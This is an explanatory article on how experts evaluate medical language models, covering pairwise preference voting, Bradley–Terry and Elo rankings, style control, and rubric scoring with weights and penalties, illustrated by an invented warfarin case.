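# How experts rate medical language models: pairwise preference, rubric scoring and the effect of rater design

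## What are experts asked to do when they rate a medical model's answers?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer medical questions in ordinary prose. Patients ask them about symptoms and tablets, and doctors ask them for second opinions. To find out how good the answers are, researchers often give clinicians one of two tasks. The clinicians either choose the better of two answers to the same question, which is a *pairwise preference*, or score a single answer against a written set of criteria, which is a *rubric*. Each item in the rubric is a *criterion*, such as accuracy or "tells the user to call an ambulance". Researchers then use the votes or scores to rank the models. They disagree about whether the top-ranked model can be assumed to be the safest, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly the clinicians were asked.

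### An invented case

The following case and its scores are invented. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a swollen knee and asks a chatbot which painkiller to take. Answer A is long and warm, has neat headings, and suggests ibuprofen. Answer B, which is a few sentences long, warns against ibuprofen, asks whether the patient has noticed any bleeding, and says to call the clinic.

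Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and makes platelets less sticky, which can cause a serious bleed in someone whose blood already clots slowly. The question about bleeding also matters because a swollen knee in a patient on warfarin may itself be a bleed into the joint. Answer A is therefore the dangerous one, but it is more attractive in its *surface features*, meaning its length, formatting, tone and other properties of presentation.

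### Why exam scores are not enough

For years, developers mainly reported how their models did on multiple-choice exams, especially MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. These exams are easy to score because a computer only has to compare each answer with the key. The scores are also useful, because a model that lacks information about how warfarin and ibuprofen interact is unlikely to explain the interaction to a patient.

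The writer of an exam question has already done much of an adviser's work by picking out the facts that matter and making sure that one option is right. If the warfarin case were an exam item with ibuprofen, naproxen, aspirin and paracetamol as the options, a model that picked paracetamol would get full marks. But that score wouldn't show whether the model would have asked about bleeding, or would have noticed the warfarin if the patient had mentioned it in passing.

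Researchers can measure how much the answer options help. Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, gave three models the same medical questions with and without a list of options, and the models' accuracy fell by an average of 39.43 percentage points without the list. When the researchers removed the question and left only the options, GPT-4o still chose correctly 37.34% of the time. These models are long out of date, so the size of the drop should not be taken as a measure of current ones. But people's scores also dropped, by 22.29 points, as one would expect if the format itself helps.

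A newer experiment tested the opposite skill, declining to answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half of 500 MedQA questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still chose a wrong option on 55% to 81% of the altered questions (64% for GPT-5.4, 81% for Claude Opus 4.7). A prompt that urged caution lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. An ordinary exam has no such questions, so always answering doesn't lower a model's score, even though much of answer B's merit is that it waits for more information before drawing a conclusion.

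Multiple-choice exams also can't measure what an answer leaves out, because the model only chooses from listed options. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built test cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so these figures alone are not a reason to avoid using the models.

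Clinicians are needed to judge free-text answers because both automatic metrics and lay readers can miss serious errors. An older method has a computer count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Med*, call the usual metrics of this kind unreliable. In the warfarin case, "take ibuprofen" and "do not take ibuprofen" give opposite advice but differ by only two words. Lay readers are unreliable too, because someone who needs to ask a medical question is unlikely to know enough to spot an error in the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated inaccurate answers from a model about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors.

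Clinicians have little time to rate answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) notes that free-text tests are hard to run at scale because they need expert annotation. Many studies therefore use a *model grader*, a language model that applies the rubric or picks the better answer in place of a person.

### Choosing and scoring

In the pairwise task, the rater sees two answers side by side and picks one or, in some studies, declares a tie. The rater is usually *blinded*, meaning they don't know which model or person wrote each answer. After enough votes, an analyst can fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model that uses the wins and losses to estimate a single strength score for each model or person.

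Comparing answers in pairs reduces the effect of question difficulty and rater strictness, because both answers address the same question and the same person judges them. But a vote for B does not record the reason for the choice, or whether B was only slightly better or A could have put somebody in hospital. It also does not record whether either answer was acceptable, since one could still have won if both had recommended ibuprofen. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) object to compressing many criteria into one choice. They think this is hazardous where safety is at stake, because an answer can win by being clear and confident even when it is less accurate than its rival.

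With a rubric, the rater scores an answer on a scale instead of comparing it with another answer. Each point on the scale has an *anchor*, a description of what that point means, so that two raters who both write down "−1" are more likely to mean the same thing. Elhassan and colleagues use a scale from −2 (dangerous or materially misleading) through 0 (mixed) to +2 (strong). Some criteria concern style, and others are *safety-critical*, which means that a low score indicates a patient could be harmed. For safety-critical criteria, a study can report a *failure rate*, the share of ratings at or below a level that the researchers defined in advance as clinically unacceptable. On Elhassan and colleagues' scale, that level is −1.

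A clinician who scored the two warfarin answers in this way might fill in the form as follows (the scores are invented).

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −1 | +2 |
| Harmlessness | −2 | +2 |
| Completeness | +1 | 0 |
| Clarity | +2 | +1 |

The form shows that answer A fails on both safety-critical criteria and does best on clarity. A vote by the same clinician would have recorded only which answer they preferred.

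Rubrics also lose information, but of a different kind. They don't record qualities that nobody wrote into them, even ones that impressed the rater. A rater's strictness affects rubric scores directly, whereas it largely cancels out when the rater compares two answers. A five-point scale is also coarse, so two answers may get the same score on every item even though the clinician would choose between them without hesitation. And to rank answers from rubric scores, somebody has to decide how much weight to give clarity relative to harm. In a pairwise vote, the rater makes that decision without stating it, and perhaps differently each time.

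The four criteria above would fit any medical answer, but a rubric can also be written for one patient. For this patient, it could include the items "warns against ibuprofen" and "says to call the clinic". Such specific rubrics move the experts' work to an earlier stage. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug, on a nine-point scale of benefit against harm. A grader model later checked which of these actions each model had recommended. The experts in such a study rate what an answer might contain, not the models' answers, so the result depends on whether they thought of everything that matters and whether the grader correctly matches the answers to the list.

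### How the two tasks came into medicine

Both tasks are older than language models, but their present form in medicine goes back to work at Google. In December 2022, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* that Flan-PaLM had answered 67.6% of MedQA questions correctly, more than 17 points above the previous record. But when clinicians read its long answers to consumers' questions, they judged 29.7% potentially harmful, compared with 6.5% of answers written by other clinicians. They found only 61.9% of the model's answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of the clinicians' answers. After the model was tuned further on examples from clinicians to produce Med-PaLM, the share judged potentially harmful fell to 5.8%.

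Those clinicians filled in a form with twelve questions, or axes. One asked about agreement with scientific consensus, and two asked about the possible extent and likelihood of harm. Six asked for evidence of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The other three covered content that should not be there, missing content, and possible bias against a group of patients. To design the form, the team drew on focus groups and interviews with clinicians in Britain, the United States and India, and revised the instructions until three clinicians' trial ratings converged. In the main study, however, only one clinician rated each answer.

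The Google team added the pairwise task for the successor model, Med-PaLM 2, because scores for single answers to 140 questions had not clearly separated the new model from physicians (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*). The team showed physicians pairs of answers to 1,066 questions, blinded and in random order, and asked them to choose one on each of nine axes, for example "Which answer has a greater likelihood of possible harm?" The raters favoured the model's answers over the physicians' on eight of the nine axes. The physicians' answers did better on the other, which covered inaccurate or irrelevant content.

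This result doesn't establish that pairwise comparison is more sensitive, because the number of questions also grew more than sevenfold when the task changed, and either change could have revealed the differences. The team acknowledged that answer length may also have contributed to the ratings. On the smaller set of questions, the model's median answer was 794 characters long, compared with 337.5 for the physicians. Asking raters to make nine choices instead of one preserves some of the reasons that a single vote discards, but it still doesn't show how good each answer is on its own, since the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful.

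From 2025, both tasks became the basis of standing platforms and benchmarks. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician-only arena that opened in March 2025, where clinicians put their own questions to two randomly chosen models and vote on the answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI published the same year, uses rubrics instead. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. On MOOVE, the platform from which Elhassan and colleagues take their data, clinicians vote on a pair of answers and also score both, so a clinician's votes can be compared with the same clinician's scores. By 2026 they had cast 26,804 votes on 13 models.

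### Reliability and validity

A rating lacks *reliability* if another clinician, or the same one a month later, would have given a different rating. Even a reliable rating can lack *validity*, which means it measures something other than what the researchers wanted to measure. If they want to know how safe a model is, a valid rating goes down when the answer becomes more dangerous.

Suppose that two hundred clinicians read the two warfarin answers in a hurry and nearly all choose A because it looks thorough, and another two hundred do the same the next month. The vote is highly reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of safety because it favors the less safe answer. Elhassan and colleagues point out that, for rankings as a whole, more comparisons narrow the margin of error around each model's position but can leave the gap between preference and safety unchanged. Low reliability does limit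 validity, however. If harm scores for the same answer range from −2 to +2, a single score reveals little about harm, though the average of many may still be informative.

Most statistics in this field measure reliability. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often different raters give the same answer the same rating. *Kappa* corrects that agreement for the amount expected by chance, and the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. High values do not establish that the ratings are valid. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, raters who judged answers one at a time reached a kappa above 0.8 on ten of twelve questions and above 0.6 on the other two. Singhal and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their rubric had not been formally validated.

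Validity is harder to establish because it requires comparing the ratings with something outside them. Researchers can use MOOVE to test votes against rubric scores, but those scores are also judgements, and Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not measure what happens to patients. Harm ratings generally have the same limitation. In the first Med-PaLM study, Singhal and colleagues told raters to judge harm on the assumption that a consumer or a physician might act on the answer. A harm score is therefore a forecast, and nobody in that study could check whether it would have come true.

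## How do pairwise votes become a ranking of models?

If clinicians compare two language models, A and B, on 100 questions and prefer A's answer 60 times, the vote count is enough to rank A above B. Ranking a dozen models is harder when some pairs have been compared often and others hardly at all, and when the results of different pairs aren't fully consistent. Most platforms therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score and uses the scores to predict the result of every pairing.

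### From wins to strengths

Give A and B positive strengths, a and b. The chance that A wins a vote is then A's share of the total:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Ernst Zermelo published this formula in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. It is easier to handle with logarithms. Let the *score* of each model be the natural logarithm of its strength, and let d be A's score minus B's. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a, and writing b/a as e^(−d), gives

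P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when d is zero and approaches 1 as d grows. Solving for d gives the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. In the example, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so d is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

*Maximum likelihood*, which chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable, gives the same value. The log-likelihood here is 60 ln P + 40 ln(1 − P). Its slope with respect to d is 60 − 100P, which is zero when P is 0.6.

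With three or more models, one set of scores may not match every result. Suppose each pair of models gets 100 votes, and A beats B and B beats C at odds of 1.5 (60 votes to 40). Score differences add up, so A should beat C at odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. If A in fact wins only 60 of its 100 votes against C, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. The maximum likelihood fit is a compromise that gives A a 57% chance of beating B, B a 57% chance of beating C, and A a 63% chance of beating C. With these chances, each model's expected wins equal its actual wins (120 for A, 100 for B and 80 for C). In general, the computer fits the scores by adjusting them until expected and actual wins match for every model.

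Only differences between scores matter, so platforms can choose a convenient scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of the French government's public arena Compar:IA, multiplies each score by 400/ln 10 and sets the average rating at 1000. On this scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. A 100-point gap means odds of about 1.78 to one, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the votes. Model A's 60% equals a 70-point lead.

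Analysts usually *bootstrap* the ratings to estimate how much they could vary by chance. A computer draws 100 votes at random from the 100 real ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the scores, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For model A, that range would run from about 50% to 70% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of between almost zero and about 145 points.

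*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the public site MedArena was modelled on, compares the bootstrap with "sandwich" standard errors. It uses the latter, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is only roughly true. A bootstrap that resamples single votes treats them as independent. If one clinician casts 80 votes, it counts them as 80 separate opinions, and the interval is too narrow. Resampling by clinician, keeping each clinician's votes together, would avoid this if the platform records who voted.

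### Elo ratings

Some platforms also report Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the same curve but updates the ratings after every vote. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model's new rating as its old rating plus K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that scales the change. A model rated 1100 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1000, so with K at 4 it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.44 points if it wins and drops 2.56 if it loses.

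Elo gives recent votes more influence. The same votes in a different order can therefore produce different Elo ratings, whereas Bradley–Terry uses all the votes at once, as *SciArena* (2025) points out. Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change. Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry because, according to Chiang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry scores are better for statistical estimation.

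A small K also keeps a model with few votes close to its starting rating, however badly it does. On MedArena, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an Elo rating of 979 and a Bradley–Terry rating of 810, mostly because it had too few votes for its Elo rating to move far.

### Ties and "neither"

The formula doesn't account for ties, yet ties made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in the three arena datasets that Tang and colleagues examined. Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, count each tie as half a win for both models. The choice changes the size of a lead. If the clinicians in the example had also declared 50 ties, counting them as half wins would give A 85 wins in 150 votes, and its lead would shrink from 70 points to 47.

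A third solution, which Davidson proposed in 1970, treats a tie as a separate outcome. For two models with strengths a and b, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the strengths, √(ab), multiplied by a constant estimated from the data. The odds of a win against a loss remain a to b, and ties are most likely between models of equal strength. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reviews this method and its alternatives.

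Most ties, though, probably don't mean the models are equal. Tang and colleagues found that four rating systems predicted votes 0.5% to 3% better, in relative terms, when ties did not change the ratings. The easiest questions were 1.37 times as likely as others to end in a tie, while the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. A clinician may declare a tie on an easy question simply because any decent model would get it right.

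Unlike a tie, a "neither" vote is a judgment of each answer on its own merits. Counting it as a tie would treat two dangerous answers like two excellent ones. Moondra and colleagues exclude "neither" votes, which keeps them from distorting the ranking but discards the only votes in a pairwise task that record an unacceptable answer.

The rate of "neither" votes can't be compared directly across years, because voters' standards can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed since their release. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Voters, including repeat voters, had become harder to please but still preferred the same models.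 Monthly corrections estimated from other unchanged models removed most of the drift, so a platform that wants to track unacceptable answers could keep a few old models in circulation for comparison.

### Where a single score fails

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that a Bradley–Terry ranking requires an unbiased sample of comparisons and a chain of comparisons that links every model to every other. Asking both models in a pair the same question removes much of the bias, but the mix of questions can still affect the ranking. For example, if model A wins 70% of its votes against model B on drug doses and 30% on letters to insurers, the two come out level when users ask for both equally often, but A leads when they ask mostly about doses. A third model that met A on doses and B on letters would face each on its stronger task, which would lower the third model's rating.

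Chiang and colleagues give less weight to votes on pairs that the site showed more often, which corrects for uneven sampling but not for differences in what voters want. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 Arena votes and found that rankings for single languages predicted the votes much more confidently than the global one did. Grok-4, in the global top five, fell to 52nd of 52 in the ranking from Afro-Asiatic languages, although a small group of votes can produce an extreme rank by chance. They also stress that 72% of decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair. This does not by itself show that voters' tastes differ, because the figure would be the same if everyone had the same tastes and the better model won 64% of the votes in every pair.

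Preferences can also be *intransitive*: A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. If each of these wins comes 60% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 60%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that, in general, a set of scores can fit the pairwise log-odds exactly only if they sum to zero around every closed loop of models.

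Xing also shows that the ranking can go wrong without such a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 88%. After 100 votes on each pair, A has 120 wins and B has 128, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first, even though A beat both of its rivals. According to Xing, this happens when raters see B's advantage over C at a glance but have to look hard for A's advantage over either, as they might if the difference were in a drug dose. A vote near 50–50 may mean that two answers are about equally good or that the difference between them is large but hard to notice, and the votes alone don't distinguish these cases.

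On the large public arena, the damage to the order of the ranking seems small. Xing found more cycles in the Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would explain. But Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that methods that allow for cycles predicted unseen votes hardly any better, and that their own correction barely moved the leaderboard. The predicted odds between related models were less accurate. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. A hospital that wants to know whether a new version improves on the old one would do better to look at the votes between those two than to subtract their ratings.

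### MedArena

MedArena applies this method to clinicians' votes. Users from the United States sign in through Doximity, a network for medical professionals that checks their licences, or give a National Provider Identifier, which the site verifies. Clinicians elsewhere supply credentials that nobody checks. By 1 November 2025, Wu and colleagues had collected 1,571 preferences from 357 users. Of those who stated their credentials, 84% were physicians, and 62% of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience. The median time spent on a pair of answers was 55 seconds.

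Only a third of the clinicians' questions were like the factual recall questions on exams. Another third were about treatment and guidelines, about a fifth were diagnostic cases, and the rest included requests for letters, notes and explanations for patients. About 20% of the conversations went beyond a single question and answer.

Twelve models make 66 possible pairs, so there were about 24 votes per pair, compared with about 340 in the MOOVE data of Elhassan and colleagues. With 24 votes, an observed win rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 80%. Bradley–Terry reduces this uncertainty by pooling each model's results against all its opponents, but the ratings from the paper's supplement still have wide intervals.

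| Model | Elo | Bradley–Terry (95% interval) | Bradley–Terry with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1102 | 1139 (1102–1187) | 1093 |
| GPT-4o | 1072 | 1119 (1081–1149) | 1110 |
| Llama 3.1 Sonar (Perplexity) | 1009 | 1041 (999–1079) | 1051 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1008 | 1031 (986–1096) | 1023 |
| o3-mini | 981 | 1011 (979–1042) | 1022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 986 | 1004 (959–1058) | 995 |
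| o1 | 977 | 987 (932–1059) | 994 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 982 | 976 (928–1031) | 964 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 902 | 882 (834–943) | 932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 979 | 810 (576–951) | 823 |

The top two models are 20 points apart, a gap that predicts 53% of votes for the first and is not statistically significant. The intervals for third through eighth place all overlap. The data therefore support a leading pair, a broad middle and a weak end, but little finer ranking. Winners by specialty are even less certain. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in neurology with 8 wins in 13 votes.

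The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The top rating is 1110 in the text, 1128 in the main table and 1139 in the supplement. Gemini 2.5 Pro is second in the text but missing from both ratings tables; the main table omits two models because they had too few votes. All of these models are now well out of date, so MedArena is more useful as a method than for choosing a model.

Clinicians could add a reason for their choice, and did so for 153 votes (9.7%). About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity. The abstract says that clarity of presentation also came ahead of accuracy, but the results put accuracy second. These reasons are weak evidence that clinicians care more about detail than about accuracy, because few clinicians gave reasons and those who did may be unusual. Also, when both answers are correct, clinicians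 have to choose between them on something other than accuracy.

The sorting is also uncertain, because a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the categories. *MedArena.ai* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2025), a set of slides from March 2025, gives as an example of "Depth and Specificity" a comment that begins "Both are wrong" and corrects a misread microscope image. The slides used an earlier set of categories, but the same kind of error could easily have moved other complaints about accuracy into the largest group.

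### Style control

The preferred answers on MedArena were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. This might mean that clinicians like length, or that the better models happen to write more. *Style control* tries to separate the two by adding surface features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + γ × (difference in length) + similar terms for formatting

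Here γ is a coefficient fitted to the votes together with the scores. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced the method there with four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. They divide the difference in length by the combined length, so a 20-word gap counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the method has been the default view of that leaderboard since May 2025.

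In 2024 the site put the length coefficient at about 0.25 per standard deviation. If this held for the clinicians in the first example, and A's answers were always one standard deviation longer than B's, length would account for 0.25 of A's lead of 0.41. A would then be expected to win only 54% of votes between answers of equal length. The estimate of the length effect has to come from other pairs of models and from answers longer or shorter than a model usually writes, because votes on a single pair can't separate the effect of a constant difference in length from the rest of A's lead.

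When Wu and colleagues fitted such a model to the MedArena votes, with citations as a fifth feature, length no longer had a significant effect. Bold text significantly increased a response's chance of winning, and lists significantly reduced it. Ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the ranking does not depend on superficial features.

The first of these results is weaker than it sounds. The estimated coefficient for length was 0.118, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.322, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as Chatbot Arena's. The effects of features that occur together are also hard to separate. On Compar:IA, the estimated effects of headers and lists each fell by about 60% when Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for the other formatting features. Some of the clinicians' preference for long answers may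 therefore have been attributed to bold text.

Individual models can also move a lot even when the overall correlation is high. Style control lowered the rating of MedArena's leader by 46 points and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 50. On Compar:IA, ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.985, yet Mistral Small fell from 9th to 33rd place and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

Even a precise coefficient would not show whether style control removes a bias or a merit. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough, or because it includes a warning that the shorter one left out, and Li and colleagues caution that length may go with quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with capability tests that involve no voting. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed with a broad index of such tests no better than the raw ranking did (correlations of 0.703 and 0.717,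 respectively). They recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right. Measuring how much presentation affects votes would require an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Style control also adjusts only for features that a program can count, and it does not cover a confident tone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may still have preferred some answers that were persuasive but wrong.

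### CLEVER

Pairwise votes can also come from a fixed set of questions, as they did for Med-PaLM 2. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) proposes a method for this. Physicians wrote 500 new cases, so that no model could have seen them in training. The cases covered summarising clinical notes, extracting facts from them, answering questions on research papers, and answering open medical questions. Three physicians then compared the models' answers in shuffled order, without knowing which model wrote which. They voted separately on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, each time choosing one answer, "neutral" or "none".

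The study compared GPT-4o with two medical models from John Snow Labs and reports mainly on the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters. On summaries, the physicians preferred the small model for factuality in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%, and rated the two equal in 22%. Excluding ties, the small model won 65% of the votes, which is a lead of about 110 rating points. Counting each tie as half a win for each model reduces the lead to about 83. On fact extraction, the small model led on factuality by 35% to 24%, but chance alone could explain that lead if each of the task's roughly 125 cases contributed one vote. On open medical questions, the task closest to what people ask a chatbot, it led by 5 percentage points on factuality but did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance.

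The method has much to recommend it, especially the fresh cases and the "none" option, but the results deserve more caution. The three physicians' agreement on factuality was close to zero, which makes a lead on that criterion hard to interpret. The study also comes from John Snow Labs, the company that trained the winning model, though the paper's conflict-of-interest statement reads "None declared". The paper describes the raters as employees of the organisation in one place and as external contractors in another. Blinding stops raters from favouring the company's model by name, but the company still chose the tasks, criteria and competitors. One of the three criteria was conciseness, and Kocaman acknowledges that the company's models may have done well on it because they were trained to be brief.

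## How does a rubric turn an answer into a score, and how does the scale change it?

A rubric gives each answer its own score, whereas even the separate votes in the CLEVER study only compared one answer with another. The rubric's designers must decide which marks raters can give for each criterion, how much each criterion counts, and whether a high mark on one can make up for a low mark on another. These decisions can reverse a ranking even when the answers and the raters stay the same.

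### General criteria on an anchored scale

One common form applies the same few criteria to every question. On MOOVE, clinicians give each criterion one of five scores, for which Elhassan and colleagues list anchors along these lines:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| +2 | Strong |
| +1 | Good overall, with minor problems |
| 0 | Mixed, or adequate only in some contexts |
| −1 | Notable problems: could mislead, or leaves out an important constraint |
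| −2 | Severe failure: dangerous or seriously misleading |

Suppose a second clinician scores the two warfarin answers on this scale, with empathy as a fifth criterion. This clinician likes A's thoroughness more than the first one did, and finds B curt. (The scores are again invented.)

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −1 | +2 |
| Harmlessness | −2 | +2 |
| Completeness | +2 | −1 |
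| Clarity | +2 | +1 |
| Empathy | +2 | −1 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

The averages are equal because a point for empathy counts as much as a point for harmlessness. A's warmth and detail make up for advice that could cause a serious bleed.

An average over many answers can hide harm in the same way, so it is a poor substitute for a failure rate. On MOOVE, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a medical version of Llama 3.3 had similar mean harmlessness scores, 0.92 and 0.93. But 7.2% of the ratings for Gemini were −1 or lower, compared with 14.8% for the Llama model, whose mean was raised by higher marks elsewhere. The two models answered different mixes of questions, so these figures don't show which one is safer.

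With −1 as the failure level, A fails on accuracy and harmlessness, the two safety-critical criteria. B also has two scores of −1, but it passes because neither is on a safety-critical criterion. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, which is a good reason to count completeness as safety-critical too, and then B would fail. Whether it deserves to fail depends on what it left out. A clinician might give B −1 for completeness because it doesn't explain how to rest the knee, or because it doesn't say which symptoms need an ambulance, and the form would show the same number in both cases.

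### Yes/no criteria with points

A rubric written for one question can name the omission. HealthBench works this way. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and the rater marks only whether the answer met it. The benchmark has 48,562 such criteria, according to Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, or nearly ten per conversation. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write out the formula, which in words is:

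score = points of all criteria the answer meets ÷ sum of all positive points

A negative criterion describes something undesirable, so an answer that "meets" it loses points. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPD Before RL* that serious errors can push the score below zero.

An invented rubric of this kind for the warfarin question might look as follows.

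| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and similar drugs | +8 | no | yes |
| Asks about bleeding | +5 | no | yes |
| Says to call the clinic | +5 | no | yes |
| Names a safer painkiller | +4 | no | no |
| Explains how to rest and cool the knee | +3 | yes | no |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −9 | yes | no |

The positive points add up to 25. B earns 18 of them and scores 18/25 = 0.72. A earns 3 and loses 9, so it scores −6/25 = −0.24.

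With a rubric, the rater decides whether B does five or six particular things rather than how complete it is in general, though physicians often disagree even about those. Whoever wrote the criteria and chose the points has already made much of the judgement. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for this, because the people who wrote its rubrics gave no transparent reason for ranking one element above another. The points in the warfarin rubric, 8 for the warning and 5 for the question about bleeding, also rest only on its author's opinion.

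Under this formula, the same penalty also counts for less in a longer rubric. Recommending ibuprofen lowers A's score by 9 of 25 points, or 36 percentage points. If the rubric's author added five more helpful items worth 5 points each, the positive total would be 50 and the same mistake would lower the score by only 18 percentage points. An author who lists every useful thing an answer could contain therefore has to raise the penalties too, to keep their effect.

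Analysts also have to decide what to do with scores below zero. Gumus sets them to zero for each answer. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of 525 conversations with clinicians, keeps negative scores and limits only the final mean to the reporting range, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). If a model gives answer A to one patient and answer B to another, its mean score is 0.24 when the negative score is kept and 0.36 when it is set to zero. Setting negative scores to zero means that dangerous advice scores no lower than a blank answer, so a model is penalized less for guessing when it is unsure.

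### Weights, penalties and caps

Designers can make harm count for more in several ways. The table below applies some of them to the second clinician's scores.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy and harmlessness count double | 0 | 1.0 |
| Negative scores on these two criteria count triple | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Harmlessness of −1 or below caps the total at −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
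| −1 or below on either of the two criteria is a failure | fails | passes |

B comes out ahead under all four alternatives, but some guard better than others against a polished, dangerous answer. With weights and penalties, enough high marks can still offset harm. If the form had three more criteria, such as tone, layout and grammar, and A scored +2 on each, its average under the tripled penalty would rise from −0.6 to about 0.4. Under a cap or a failure rule, extra marks for style make no difference.

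*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) scores answers to 47 questions on women's health, using a rubric of 23 criteria that includes penalties. An answer earns 6 points if it recommends nothing unsafe and loses 5 if it recommends something unsafe. It earns 2 points for following the task's instructions and loses 1 for failing to. The paper says this scoring guarantees that a well-formatted but dangerous answer cannot score well.

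Splitting the safety criterion's 11 points into a reward and a penalty doesn't prevent an unsafe answer from scoring highly. Raw scores run from −58 to +92, and Maurya and colleagues convert them to percentages by adding 58 and dividing by 150. Since every answer either passes or fails the safety criterion, the split has the same effect as giving it a weight of 11 out of 150. An answer that is perfect except for one unsafe recommendation therefore gets 92.7%, far above the benchmark's 80% threshold for "Correct". Answer A would probably fail related criteria as well. If it also failed those on the core conclusion, factual errors and contraindications, it would lose 33 points in total and could still reach 78%.

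A penalty works better when it is large relative to the total points an answer can earn. Gumus's benchmark tests how well models search for and summarise clinical evidence. Its positive criteria add up to between 10 and 12 points, and it deducts 6 points for a made-up citation, so one such citation reduces an otherwise perfect 12-point answer to 50%.

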